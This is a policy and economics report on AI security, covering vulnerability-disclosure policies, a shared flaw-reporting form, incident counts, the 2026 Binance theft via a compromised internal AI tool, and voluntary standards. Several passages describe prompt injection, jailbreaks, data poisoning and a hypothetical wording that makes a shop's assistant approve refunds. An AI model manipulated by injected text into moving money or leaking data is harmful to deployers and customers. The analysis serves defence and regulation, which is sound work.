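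Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the finder could not show enough harm, and seven because they considered the behaviour expected. Five cited results that could not be reproduced, four cited low risk, and two said no patch was possible. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI wrote that model safety issues are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It accepts reports of them through a separate channel and offers no reward.

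There is a reasonable case for these exclusions, because a bounty pays for a defined defect that an engineer can fix. A company that paid for every false or offensive answer could keep paying indefinitely without becoming more secure. But the exclusions also rule out reports of universal jailbreaks, which is why Anthropic runs a bounty specifically for those. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track all harmful output, even if some of it doesn't qualify for a bounty.

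People who find flaws also face legal risk, because testing someone else's system without permission can be a crime. Many policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI had one, compared with 18% of the others. Pay is less of an obstacle where a bounty programme exists. Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

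The study left out companies that merely add a chatbot to their website, so the furniture shop would not have appeared in the sample. If a customer discovers that a certain wording makes the shop's assistant approve refunds, it is unclear whom to tell. The model's provider may answer that the shop should not have let the model trigger payments, and the shop probably has no disclosure policy. A preliminary check by Piao and colleagues suggested that smaller vendors using off-the-shelf AI had not yet begun to address AI flaws in their policies.

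### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

An AI flaw often affects several companies' models. In the second Gray Swan competition, for example, injections that worked on one company's model also worked on others'. Someone who finds such a flaw and wants to tell every affected provider must work out which providers those are and fill in a different form for each.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. OpenAI's bug-bounty form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. Some AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longer forms did not necessarily collect the information developers needed. For example, to investigate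 a problem with Claude, Anthropic needs to know the version and whether the person used its website, its programming interface or another company's product, but most systems recorded only the model's name.

The team then built a shared form, FLARE-AI. A finder first answers a few questions that classify the problem, and the answers determine which further details the form requests. Only six fields are compulsory. The software turns the answers into a standard report that other programs can read. The finder can download the report without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

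FLARE-AI accepts reports of flaws that have not yet hurt anyone, as well as incidents that have. It also warns about material that is illegal to possess regardless of intent, such as sexual images of children, which a tester might otherwise attach as proof. Only one of the 12 existing reporting systems gave such guidance.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers and 14 academic researchers. Developers wanted enough detail to investigate, while finders wanted a short form. The consultation makes recipients more likely to accept the reports, though several of the project's contributors work for organisations that would receive them.

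FLARE-AI removes much of the duplicated paperwork, but each recipient still decides what is in scope, so five providers could all reject the same jailbreak report. Each additional recipient also increases the risk that an unrepaired flaw will leak. Wide distribution is most useful for flaws that transfer easily between models, because an attacker who learns of one provider's repair can try the same text on the others.

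A common report format could also improve the statistics. Five databases may now describe the same flaw in five different ways, so an analyst who adds up their entries will count it five times. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents makes it more urgent to agree on what counts as one incident.

### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports from journalists, researchers and the public. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and matched 320 of them to 47 of the vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26%, and misinformation for 15%. The two categories closest to security, attacks on AI systems and lack of capability or robustness, together made up 29%.

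That is about 93 incidents over 14 years, some of which had no attacker, since a model can also fail because it lacks capability. Participants in the second Gray Swan competition alone recorded thousands of successful injections. Real attacks are not necessarily rare, because many may go unreported. Journalists easily find misinformation because it is meant to attract attention, but companies may never discover a data theft, and those that do have good reasons to fix the vulnerability without disclosing it.

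The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes entries that do not describe attacks on AI systems. *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (OECD, 2026) covers a new product that lets AI agents make cryptocurrency payments, and its AI-written summary mentions only possible future harm. *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (OECD, 2026) describes AI that prevented crime. Such entries may help people follow news about AI risks, but a rising total would not show that attacks were increasing.

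The second entry also shows how companies count their own successes. According to the summary, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used AI to stop 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Without the number of attempts that got through, nobody can calculate a success rate. If the systems became more sensitive and flagged twice as many harmless messages, the total could rise even though the threat hadn't changed.

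### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Binance published an initial report five days later. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters story, and Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) describe the sequence of events.

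In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the download posed as an installer for a popular AI coding tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets.

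In September, the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fictitious company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes and were still withdrawing funds nearly four hours after the first theft.

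The AI tool helped the attackers move from an ordinary engineer's computer to the two most important ones. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" could equally describe a prompt injection that manipulated a model or an attacker who logged in with the engineer's account and used the tool with the engineer's access. A more resistant model would help in the first case but might not in the second, whereas tighter permissions on the tool could limit the damage in either.

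The other steps needed no AI. Ori Segal, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, lists a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal runs a company that sells software for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it benefits commercially from the threat of fake interviews. But Segal's main advice, which doesn't depend on that product, is to run strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine (a temporary computer simulated in software) and never on a work computer.

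Segal also points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interviewer has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but such reluctance could delay reports at any company, and promising not to punish these employees would take almost no effort.

By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted. Binance promised to cover all customer losses, so the share of the loss that falls on the deployer, *s* in the formula for exposure, is unusually high. The theft would also dominate any total of AI-related losses for 2026 that included it. It would add $6.3 billion to a count of all incidents involving an AI tool, but might add nothing if only attacks that fooled a model were counted.

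Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats during 2026. In June, it could reasonably have counted the infected computer as another stopped threat.

### Common attacks and laboratory attacks

The strongest evidence of widespread harm concerns the software around models. The TeamPCP campaign, which included the March attack on LiteLLM, had more than 1,000 victims, and the Binance attackers also used stolen credentials in their last step. Jailbreaking is common too, and Longpre and colleagues note that many people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them. Most other attacks are less well documented outside research.

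| Attack | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|
| Compromised packages and stolen credentials | Criminal campaigns with many victims |
| Jailbreaks | Widely shared by users, but with little record of the resulting harm |
| Distillation | Detailed accusations from providers and US agencies, which the Chinese government disputes |
| Prompt injection | Many demonstrations on products in use, but few confirmed victims |
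| Adversarial examples | Disguised malware is routine, while attacks on road signs come mainly from experiments |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Mostly experiments, with the DeepSeek R1 case as an exception |
| Membership inference and theft of parameters | Researchers' tests |

Prompt injection attacks are the hardest to count. Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection works against commercial products, and US agencies have accused MiniMax of attempting it. Attacks like EchoLeak and ShadowLeak give the victim little to notice, so a low number of confirmed victims could mean either that such thefts are rare or that they are well hidden. By contrast, victims of the LiteLLM malware can check which version they installed.

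Counts this uneven make it risky to compare countries with different security rules. The number of recorded breaches is

recorded breaches = actual breaches × share noticed × share reported

In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 1,000 deployers, and victims notice half of all breaches. In the country with voluntary rules, 100 deployers suffer a breach, 50 notice it, and 20% of those report it, which gives 10 records. In the country with mandatory rules, including a duty to report, 60 deployers suffer a breach, 30 notice it, and 90% of those report it, which gives 27 records. The country with mandatory rules would look almost three times as dangerous, although it had 40% fewer breaches.

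The number of breaches also depends on the number of deployers. If twice as many companies use AI agents next year and each faces the same risk, breaches will double even though no company is less secure. Researchers could avoid both problems by running the same test attacks against random samples of deployers under each regime, which would measure the chance of success without relying on victims to report breaches. The tests would still not measure how often criminals try to attack, or how much of the loss each deployer would bear.

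## Why deployers underinvest in security, and when a mandate helps or backfires

A company deciding how much to spend on securing an AI system compares the spending with its exposure, the loss it expects to bear itself. It counts harm to customers or other companies only if somebody makes it pay for that harm. Economists have studied this problem in ordinary computer security for 25 years, and CyBOK's *Security Economics* traces the field to Ross Anderson's work in 2001. Economists' models give reasons to expect that companies will protect their systems too little, and that a badly designed law could reduce protection further.

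### Spending when customers bear part of the loss

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how much a company should spend on security. In one version, the chance of a breach is

v / (αz + 1)

where v is the chance if the company spends nothing, z is the amount it spends and α measures how much protection each euro buys. The company wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

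z + vD / (αz + 1)

D is the loss the company itself would bear, s × L in the exposure formula. Each extra euro reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the company should stop spending when another euro would reduce its expected loss by exactly one euro. This happens when αz + 1 = √(αvD).

Suppose v is 0.5, α is 0.00001 and D is €1 million. The best choice for the company is to spend about €124,000, which leaves a 22% chance of a breach. If a breach would also cost its customers €2 million, the best amount for the company and its customers combined is about €287,000, which lowers the chance to 13%.

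| | Best for the company | Best for company and customers together |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | €124,000 | €287,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 22% | 13% |
| Company's spending plus expected loss | €347,000 | €416,000 |
| Customers' expected loss | €447,000 | €258,000 |

The higher spending saves customers €189,000 and costs the company €69,000, a net gain of €120,000 that the company has no financial reason to pursue. This gap is the basic economic case for intervention. A law could require the spending, or it could make the company compensate its customers in full, and the company would then voluntarily spend €287,000.

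The gap can be largest for companies with little to lose. With these values of v and α, a company that would bear a loss of €200,000 or less should spend nothing, because even the first euro saves it no more than a euro. A small deployer that holds sensitive records about thousands of people could be in this position.

Interviews in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, suggest that senior executives give little or no weight to harm to others when they set security budgets. The study also examined major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. The companies increased their security spending significantly immediately after the breaches. Major breaches often hurt earnings that year but usually had no significant long-term financial effect.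 Four well-known victims are a poor sample of companies in general, but if the damage to a company fades this quickly, D is small compared with the total harm.

### When one company's security depends on another's

The furniture shop's assistant might exchange messages with a courier's AI agent. If an attacker takes over the courier's agent, the next delivery update could carry an injection into the shop's system. Protecting its own system then benefits the shop less than it would if the shop operated alone, because some of the risk comes from the courier.

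Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analysed this kind of problem using airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but may receive a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. In their example, an unprotected company has a 0.2 chance of a direct loss of 1,000. Protection costs 185 and eliminates this direct risk. An unprotected partner adds a 0.1 chance of the same loss, which the company cannot prevent. A company can suffer the loss only once, so if neither protects itself, each expects to lose 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280.

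| Expected cost to one company | Its partner protects | Its partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| The company protects | 185 | 285 |
| The company does not protect | 200 | 280 |

If the courier protects its agent, the shop should protect its own too, because doing so lowers the shop's cost from 200 to 185. If the courier does not, the shop should not either, because protection would raise its cost from 280 to 285. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore stable, so the two companies can remain stuck at a cost of 280 each when they could pay 185.

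A mandate that makes both companies adopt protection at once saves each of them 95, and neither then has a reason to drop protection. The penalty for not complying can be small. By the method Kunreuther and Heal set out in an earlier version of the paper, any charge above 5 on an unprotected company makes protection the better choice whatever the other company does.

An industry association might achieve the same result by persuading both companies to act together. Persuasion would not be enough if protection cost 210. Both companies would still be better off protected, at 210 each instead of 280, but each could save 10 by dropping its own protection and relying on the other's. Only continuing enforcement, by the state or through a contract, would keep both protected.

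Underinvestment can be worse in computer networks than among airlines, because an intruder who enters through one machine may reach all the others, whereas a bomb destroys one plane. With the same figures, protecting yourself is worth 180 if you have one unprotected partner, about 70 if you have ten and about 24 if you have twenty. But Heal and Kunreuther point out in *Game Theory and Interdependencies* that if a company in a key position starts to invest, everyone else may find it worthwhile to follow. In AI, the obvious candidates for that position are the model providers and the makers of widely used packages such as LiteLLM.

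Heal and Kunreuther also consider attackers who choose their targets. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may go to the next, so protection can push crime onto neighbours. Each company therefore has more reason to protect itself when others do, but some of the spending only moves attacks to other targets. A visible security badge on the shop's website, for example, may benefit the shop more than the public.

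### Security that a buyer cannot see

Companies also underinvest when they cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers do not.

Suppose a large retailer is choosing an AI assistant. A secure one costs its vendor an extra £10,000 a year to provide and would reduce the retailer's expected losses by £15,000, so both sides could gain from the sale. But every vendor claims to be secure, and the retailer believes only half of them are, so it will pay at most £7,500 extra. This does not cover the secure vendor's extra costs, so that vendor cuts back on security or leaves the market. The retailer is then even less likely to get a secure product and has no reason to pay any extra.

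This describes the AI market fairly well, because a deployer that rents a model can't inspect it and can't tell how secure it is from its general ability or everyday answers.

The problem is less severe where buyers have test results, such as those from Gray Swan's competitions. These give providers a reason to improve, but results vary so much with the setting that a provider could make the same model look safe or dangerous by choosing which test to publish. The simplest remedy is requiring providers to publish results from a common test, which still lets buyers choose any product. A minimum standard goes further by removing the worst products from the market, even for buyers who would never read the results.

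### How a stricter standard can lower security

*Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) models a company with two security controls, only one of which the law regulates. A follow-up paper, *Security Standardization for Social Welfare in the Presence of Unverifiable Control* (Lee, 2017), explains why some controls go unregulated. An inspector can verify how often an outside reviewer checks a company's firewall rules, but cannot easily measure how diligent the company's managers are.

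The two controls may form successive barriers that an attacker must get past. In the retailer's case, these could be a filter on incoming emails, which the law regulates, and employees who watch for suspicious requests by the assistant, which it does not. As the filter improves, fewer attacks reach the employees, and the retailer has less reason to pay for their work. If the law also reduces the liability of companies that comply, the reason shrinks again. In the *Electronic Companion to “Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security”*, spending on the unregulated control depends on

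(1 − t)(1 − kt)D

where t is the share of attacks that the regulated control must stop and kt is the share of its own loss that the company escapes by complying.

Suppose the retailer expects one attack a year, and a successful attack would cost it £400,000. Every £13,900 spent on monitoring halves the share of attacks that get past the employees. The retailer spends the amount that minimises its own costs.

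| Situation | Attacks that pass the filter | Spending on monitoring | Of those, attacks that pass the employees | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law, modest filter | 50% | £46,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Law requires a better filter | 20% | £28,000 | 25% | 5% |
| Same law, and compliance halves the retailer's loss | 20% | £14,000 | 50% | 10% |

In this example, the better filter alone does not improve security, because the retailer spends less on monitoring until the attacker's chance of success returns to its original level. If compliance also protects the retailer from half the loss, that chance doubles. With the same liability relief, the required filter would have to stop 95% of attacks to make the retailer as secure as it was without the law. These figures depend on the assumed costs. In the general model, security can rise or fall even without liability relief.

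The result changes if the controls block separate routes of attack and the attacker needs only one. The retailer might have a filter against malicious emails and checks on the packages it installs. Good package checks help little if a malicious email can take over the assistant, so a stricter rule on the filter makes the checks more valuable. Here, security falls only if compliance greatly reduces liability.

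Lee recommends a lower standard where an attacker must get through successive barriers than where each barrier guards a separate entrance. Lee and colleagues also find that, when the policymaker sets the best possible standard, making the company bear more of the liability raises both security and social welfare. A legislator can therefore avoid much of the danger by not letting companies use a compliance certificate as a defence in court.

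The warning applies strongly to AI. Many defences against prompt injection are barriers that an attacker must get past one after another, and inspectors can confirm that a deployer has bought a filter more easily than they can confirm that its employees read refund requests before approving them.

A mandate can also backfire by redirecting a fixed budget. Gordon and colleagues show that if a company already spends its budget in the best way and cannot increase it, any required change lowers its security. If its existing choices are poor, the change may help or hurt, depending on whether the regulator understands the mistake. A fixed budget looks doubtful for large companies, since the four in the same study quickly found more money after a breach, but it is more plausible for small ones.

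A duty to report breaches can also distort security spending. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* concludes that such a duty may shift investment from detecting attacks to preventing them, though it can still raise welfare under some conditions. This shift would be harmful where prevention is unreliable, as it is with prompt injection, because a company that spends less on detection may never find out that its AI assistant is leaking data.

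### Fixed and flexible rules

A fixed rule specifies the control a company must have, so the company knows when it has complied, an inspector can check quickly, and competitors face the same requirement. But attackers can read the rule too. A law drafted in 2024 might reasonably have required deployers to mark off untrusted text with special delimiters. By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had shown that adaptive attacks beat that defence, but companies would have had to keep using it until the legislature changed the law. If every deployer had to install the same filter, an attacker who found a way past it could use the method against all of them.

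A flexible rule requires "appropriate" or "reasonable" security, and what that means can change with the threat. It allows a furniture shop to do less than a hospital, and a company can replace a failed defence without waiting for new legislation. But the shop may learn what was appropriate only when a regulator or court judges its security after an attack. A cautious owner will spend money on lawyers to reduce that uncertainty, and a careless one will assume the shop's existing security is enough.

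The objection to fixed rules is strongest when they name a technique, but some sound practices change slowly. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a published key that nobody had cancelled for months, and a rule requiring companies to cancel exposed keys within a day would have been as useful in 2016 as in 2026. A law can also require a test without specifying the defences, for instance a yearly attack on the system by people who know how its defences work. The testers can update their methods each year without a change in the law, though the result will depend heavily on their skill.

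Security standards can themselves contain flaws. *Compliance Cautions* (2020) examined such flaws and suggests that auditing the standards can improve security at the organisations that follow them. This is an advantage of fixed rules, because correcting one bad sentence can improve practice at thousands of companies. Under a flexible rule, each company may make its own mistake, and nobody may notice.

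Neither kind of rule has much effect without enforcement. Lee's model assumes that every company complies, and Lee cites the payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, as an example of a strictly enforceable rule. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) describes both compliance and enforcement as lacking in practice.

### Compliance costs for small companies

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. If documentation and an outside audit cost £20,000 a year, that is 2% of sales for a shop that sells £1 million a year, but 0.002% for a retailer that sells £1 billion. The small shop may switch to a less capable system or give up AI, which helps its larger competitors.

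Controls that halved the furniture shop's chance of a successful attack saved £10,000 a year in total, counting customers' losses as well as the shop's own. A rule that achieves the same reduction should cost no more than that, so one that costs £15,000 does more harm than good.

Exempting small companies would keep the cost down, but it would also exempt some of the companies with the least incentive to protect other people. A clinic with five employees can hold more sensitive data than a furniture chain with 500. Legislators can instead base security duties on the data and tools an AI system can access, so that a furniture store whose assistant only answers product questions would have few duties.

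Mandatory rules can also place duties on the provider, which can spread the cost. If a provider spends £1 million testing a model that 10,000 companies rent, the test costs £100 per company. The companies could not each afford a test of that quality, and most of them would be repeating one another's work. Each company would still have to set its own assistant's permissions.

### The argument that markets supply security

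Some economists doubt that companies invest too little in security. Romanosky (2019), in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?*, argues that the usual view ignores the consumer's part in protecting data. Repeated breaches don't prove underinvestment either. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a 13% risk remains even when the company counts all the harm to its customers, because reducing the risk further would cost more than it saved.

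Consumers can reduce some risks themselves, for instance by using a different password for each shop. They can do much less about an assistant that leaks their order history, because they often don't know which model a shop uses and can't restrict what it may look up. The argument is therefore weaker for AI deployers than for online accounts in general.

The Mercatus Center (2012), a free-market research centre at George Mason University, also objects that harm to others does not always mean the market has failed, because companies often end up taking that harm into account. Binance, for example, promised to cover all its customers' losses after the October theft, which an exchange has a strong reason to do when customers can withdraw their money. Large buyers can also write security conditions into contracts. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members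 to refuse bags from airlines that do not screen them.

These mechanisms work best when the victim knows who caused the loss and has some power over that party. Binance's customers could see that their assets were gone and knew which exchange had held them. A furniture shop customer whose address leaks through an injected email may never connect a later fraud with the shop. Insurance has a similar limitation because, in Kunreuther and Heal's account, an insurer normally pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. The shop's premium may therefore reflect the risk to the shop but not the risk its assistant poses to the courier.

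Markets can therefore provide much of the incentive for security between large companies that test each other's systems and sign detailed contracts. There is less reason to rely on markets when a small deployer holds data about people who did not choose its AI supplier and could not trace a leak back to it.

### Immature defences and unknown risks

The Gordon–Loeb model requires a company to estimate the value of the information it protects, the initial chance of a successful attack, and how further spending would change that chance (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2024). A deployer can reasonably guess the value of its order database, but it has much less basis for estimating how likely a prompt injection is to succeed against a rented model. The effect of further spending is also hard to estimate, because a defence may become far less effective once an attacker learns how it works.

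Weak defences can strengthen the case for a mandate or remove it, depending on how weak they are. If spending is only a fifth as effective as in the earlier example, the company does best by spending nothing, but the best amount for everyone together rises to about €366,000, so the gap between private and public interests widens. If spending is only a twentieth as effective, spending nothing is best for everyone together too, and a mandate would waste money.

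The two-company game has a similar weakness when applied to AI, because it assumes that protection removes the direct risk completely. Suppose instead that protection still costs 185 but only halves both the direct risk and the risk a company passes on. If both companies protect themselves, each now expects to pay

185 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 330

which is more than the 280 each would pay if neither did. The same mandate that saved each company 95 now costs each of them 50. With these figures, protection has to remove about 68% of the risk before requiring it makes the companies better off.

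Only some AI defences would pass that test. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut successful attacks on its Opus 4.5 browser agent by 82%, while the safeguards on the screen-operating version of Opus 4.6 cut them by 27% after 200 attempts. The 68% threshold is based on invented costs and would be different for a real company, but a regulator who required "safeguards" without measuring their effect could easily require ones that fail the test.

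The value of limiting permissions depends less on these unknowns. Restricting the shop's assistant to the sender's own orders reduces the loss from an injection whether the attack works 1% of the time or 50%. An inspector can test the limit by trying to open another customer's order, without examining the model.

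## Voluntary security standards and how far companies follow them

A British code of practice and a European standard limit an AI system to the permissions its job requires. An inspector could easily check whether the furniture shop's assistant meets that rule, but no law requires the shop to follow either document. The US government's main guidance on AI security is also voluntary.

### The British code and the European standard

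The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles, each with several provisions, ranging from staff training to the disposal of old models. In an earlier consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan, but the government noted repeated requests for more detail on how to apply the code. It published an implementation guide alongside the final text.

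In April 2025, the standards body ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, and on 8 December it adopted a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

The shop is what both documents call a system operator. These are some of the provisions that apply to it:

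| Provision | Wording | What it means for the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Shall | The assistant can read orders but cannot change prices |
| Test the system before deploying it | Shall | Somebody tries to inject instructions before customers can |
| Use independent testers with relevant skills | Should | The tester does not work for the shop or the provider |
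| Rerun evaluations on released models it intends to use | Shall | The shop does not rely only on the provider's results |
| Log system and user actions | Shall | The shop can reconstruct an attack |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches | Should | Somebody notices the attack |
| Publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy | Shall | A customer who finds a flaw knows where to report it |
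| Carry out due diligence on outside providers | Shall | The shop investigates a provider before choosing it |

The British code is voluntary, so a company can ignore all of it. A company that claims to follow the code must meet its requirements, marked "shall", but can skip its recommendations, marked "should". Keeping logs is a requirement and reviewing them is a recommendation, so a company that kept complete logs and never looked at them could still claim to comply.

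Companies cannot meet some of the requirements literally. Developers and system operators "shall ensure" that their AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 defences suggest that no company can promise this. But according to a later provision, AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after a company applies controls. Developers have to tell system operators about any threat they cannot fix, and the operators have to tell users. For prompt injection, that might mean a permanent warning on the shop's website.

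Another provision lets system operators take the cost of a control into account, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A small shop therefore doesn't have to buy the same defences as a bank. But the provision also lets operators judge risk by their own losses alone, so a company could follow the standard and still underinvest in security.

The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard, so following it does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. A contract can still make the standard's "shall" clauses binding, and ETSI has a separate document for assessing whether a system meets them.

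### NIST's frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, covers security along with other risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", for example, an organisation evaluates a system's security and resilience and documents the results. The organisation has to decide for itself which attacks to try and what result is good enough.

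NIST's newer work deals with security more directly. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), which adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For the furniture shop, these might mean protecting its email assistant, using a model to spot suspicious logins, and preparing employees for convincing phishing emails written by a model.

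The profile follows the general framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the profile describes outcomes and suggests priorities, then refers readers to other publications for ways to achieve those outcomes. A large company with a security department can turn them into a plan that suits its systems. The shop would probably find the European standard easier to use, because it can go through the provisions one at a time.

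NIST's Cyber AI Profile was still a draft in late 2026. Public comments closed on 30 January, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In August, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) listed the profile as a draft. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, which now uses the term "Super Intelligence", gave its status as "Reviewing Comments".

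NIST's control overlays for LLM assistants and agents should eventually be more specific, because they will list particular controls instead of outcomes.

| Voluntary instrument | Form | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Broad outcomes | Published in 2023 |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes and priorities | Preliminary draft |
| NIST's control overlays | Selected security controls | In preparation |
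| UK Code of Practice | Provisions for each role | Published in January 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Provisions for each role | Adopted in December 2025, with national publication due by September 2026 |

### Why companies follow rules they could ignore

Purchasing rules are probably the most direct incentive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small company selling AI assistants would have to spend £30,000 a year to follow the European standard. If a retail chain offers it a contract worth £80,000 a year in profit on condition that it follows the standard, the company will comply. The standard encourages such conditions, since it recommends that companies ensure their outside providers follow it too. This could spread the standard through a supply chain without legislation, but it depends on the buyer's bargaining power, and the furniture shop has very little.

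An insurer can also require controls, or charge less for cover when a company has them. A £4,000 cut in the vendor's premium would not justify spending £30,000, though it might justify one cheap control. The insurer would also need evidence that the control reduces claims, which is hard to get while companies report few prompt injection attacks.

Reputation gives companies a reason to follow rules whose results customers can see. Anyone can check whether a vendor has published a disclosure policy, yet Piao and colleagues found no way to report a vulnerability to 36% of AI vendors. Those vendors had not necessarily promised to follow any code, so the figure is little evidence of broken promises, but it suggests that reputation alone is a weak incentive even for an inexpensive and visible measure. It should be weaker still for logs and permissions, which customers can't see.

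Companies may also expect a standard to matter in a dispute. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators and others could use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for a company's diligence, even though it is voluntary. A company that ignored it might then have to explain why after a breach. Legislators can also limit the liability of companies that follow a recognised standard. This would encourage more companies to follow it, though in Lee and colleagues' model such protection can lower security.

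Fear of regulation can have a similar effect. If companies expect a strict law should voluntary measures fail, they share an interest in making those measures work. Each company may still prefer to leave the effort to the others, and the incentive weakens once companies stop expecting the law.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the two commitments that dealt directly with security, the companies promised to protect the weights (the learned parameters) of unreleased models and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

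Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. One indicator was whether a company limited access to model weights to employees who needed it. The team searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a zero if it found none. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

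The final scores total 256 out of 480 points, an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had the least time, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself earned points for sharing information, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

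| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing by internal and external red teams | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 23% |

The high score for watermarks is misleading because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the nine companies that did not develop models that produce images or audio.

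Because of the same rule, the paper gives two averages for protecting weights, 17% and 22.9%. In the first version, Palantir scored zero. The 16 companies together had 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%, and 11 companies had none. Wang and colleagues later decided that Palantir was not a developer of frontier models and gave it all three points by default. This raised the total to 11 points, or 22.9%, and left ten companies at zero, but they did not update the figures in the abstract. The correct average is therefore 22.9%, but this includes full points for Palantir, which may have no weights to protect. Without Palantir, the average is 17.8%, and ten of the remaining 15 companies score zero.

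A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may reasonably keep its defences secret. Still, some companies disclosed useful information. Anthropic reported a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI described the service that controls access to its weights. Others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

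The 34% score for outside reporting is better evidence of inaction, because a bug bounty only works if researchers know about it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty as proof that it had kept the commitment, but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues also could not tell which of the companies' actions resulted from the commitments. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising anything to the White House. To make the effect of the commitments clearer, the researchers recommend that companies report after six months what they did for each one, and especially what they changed. They also recommend more precise wording and different commitments for companies with different roles.

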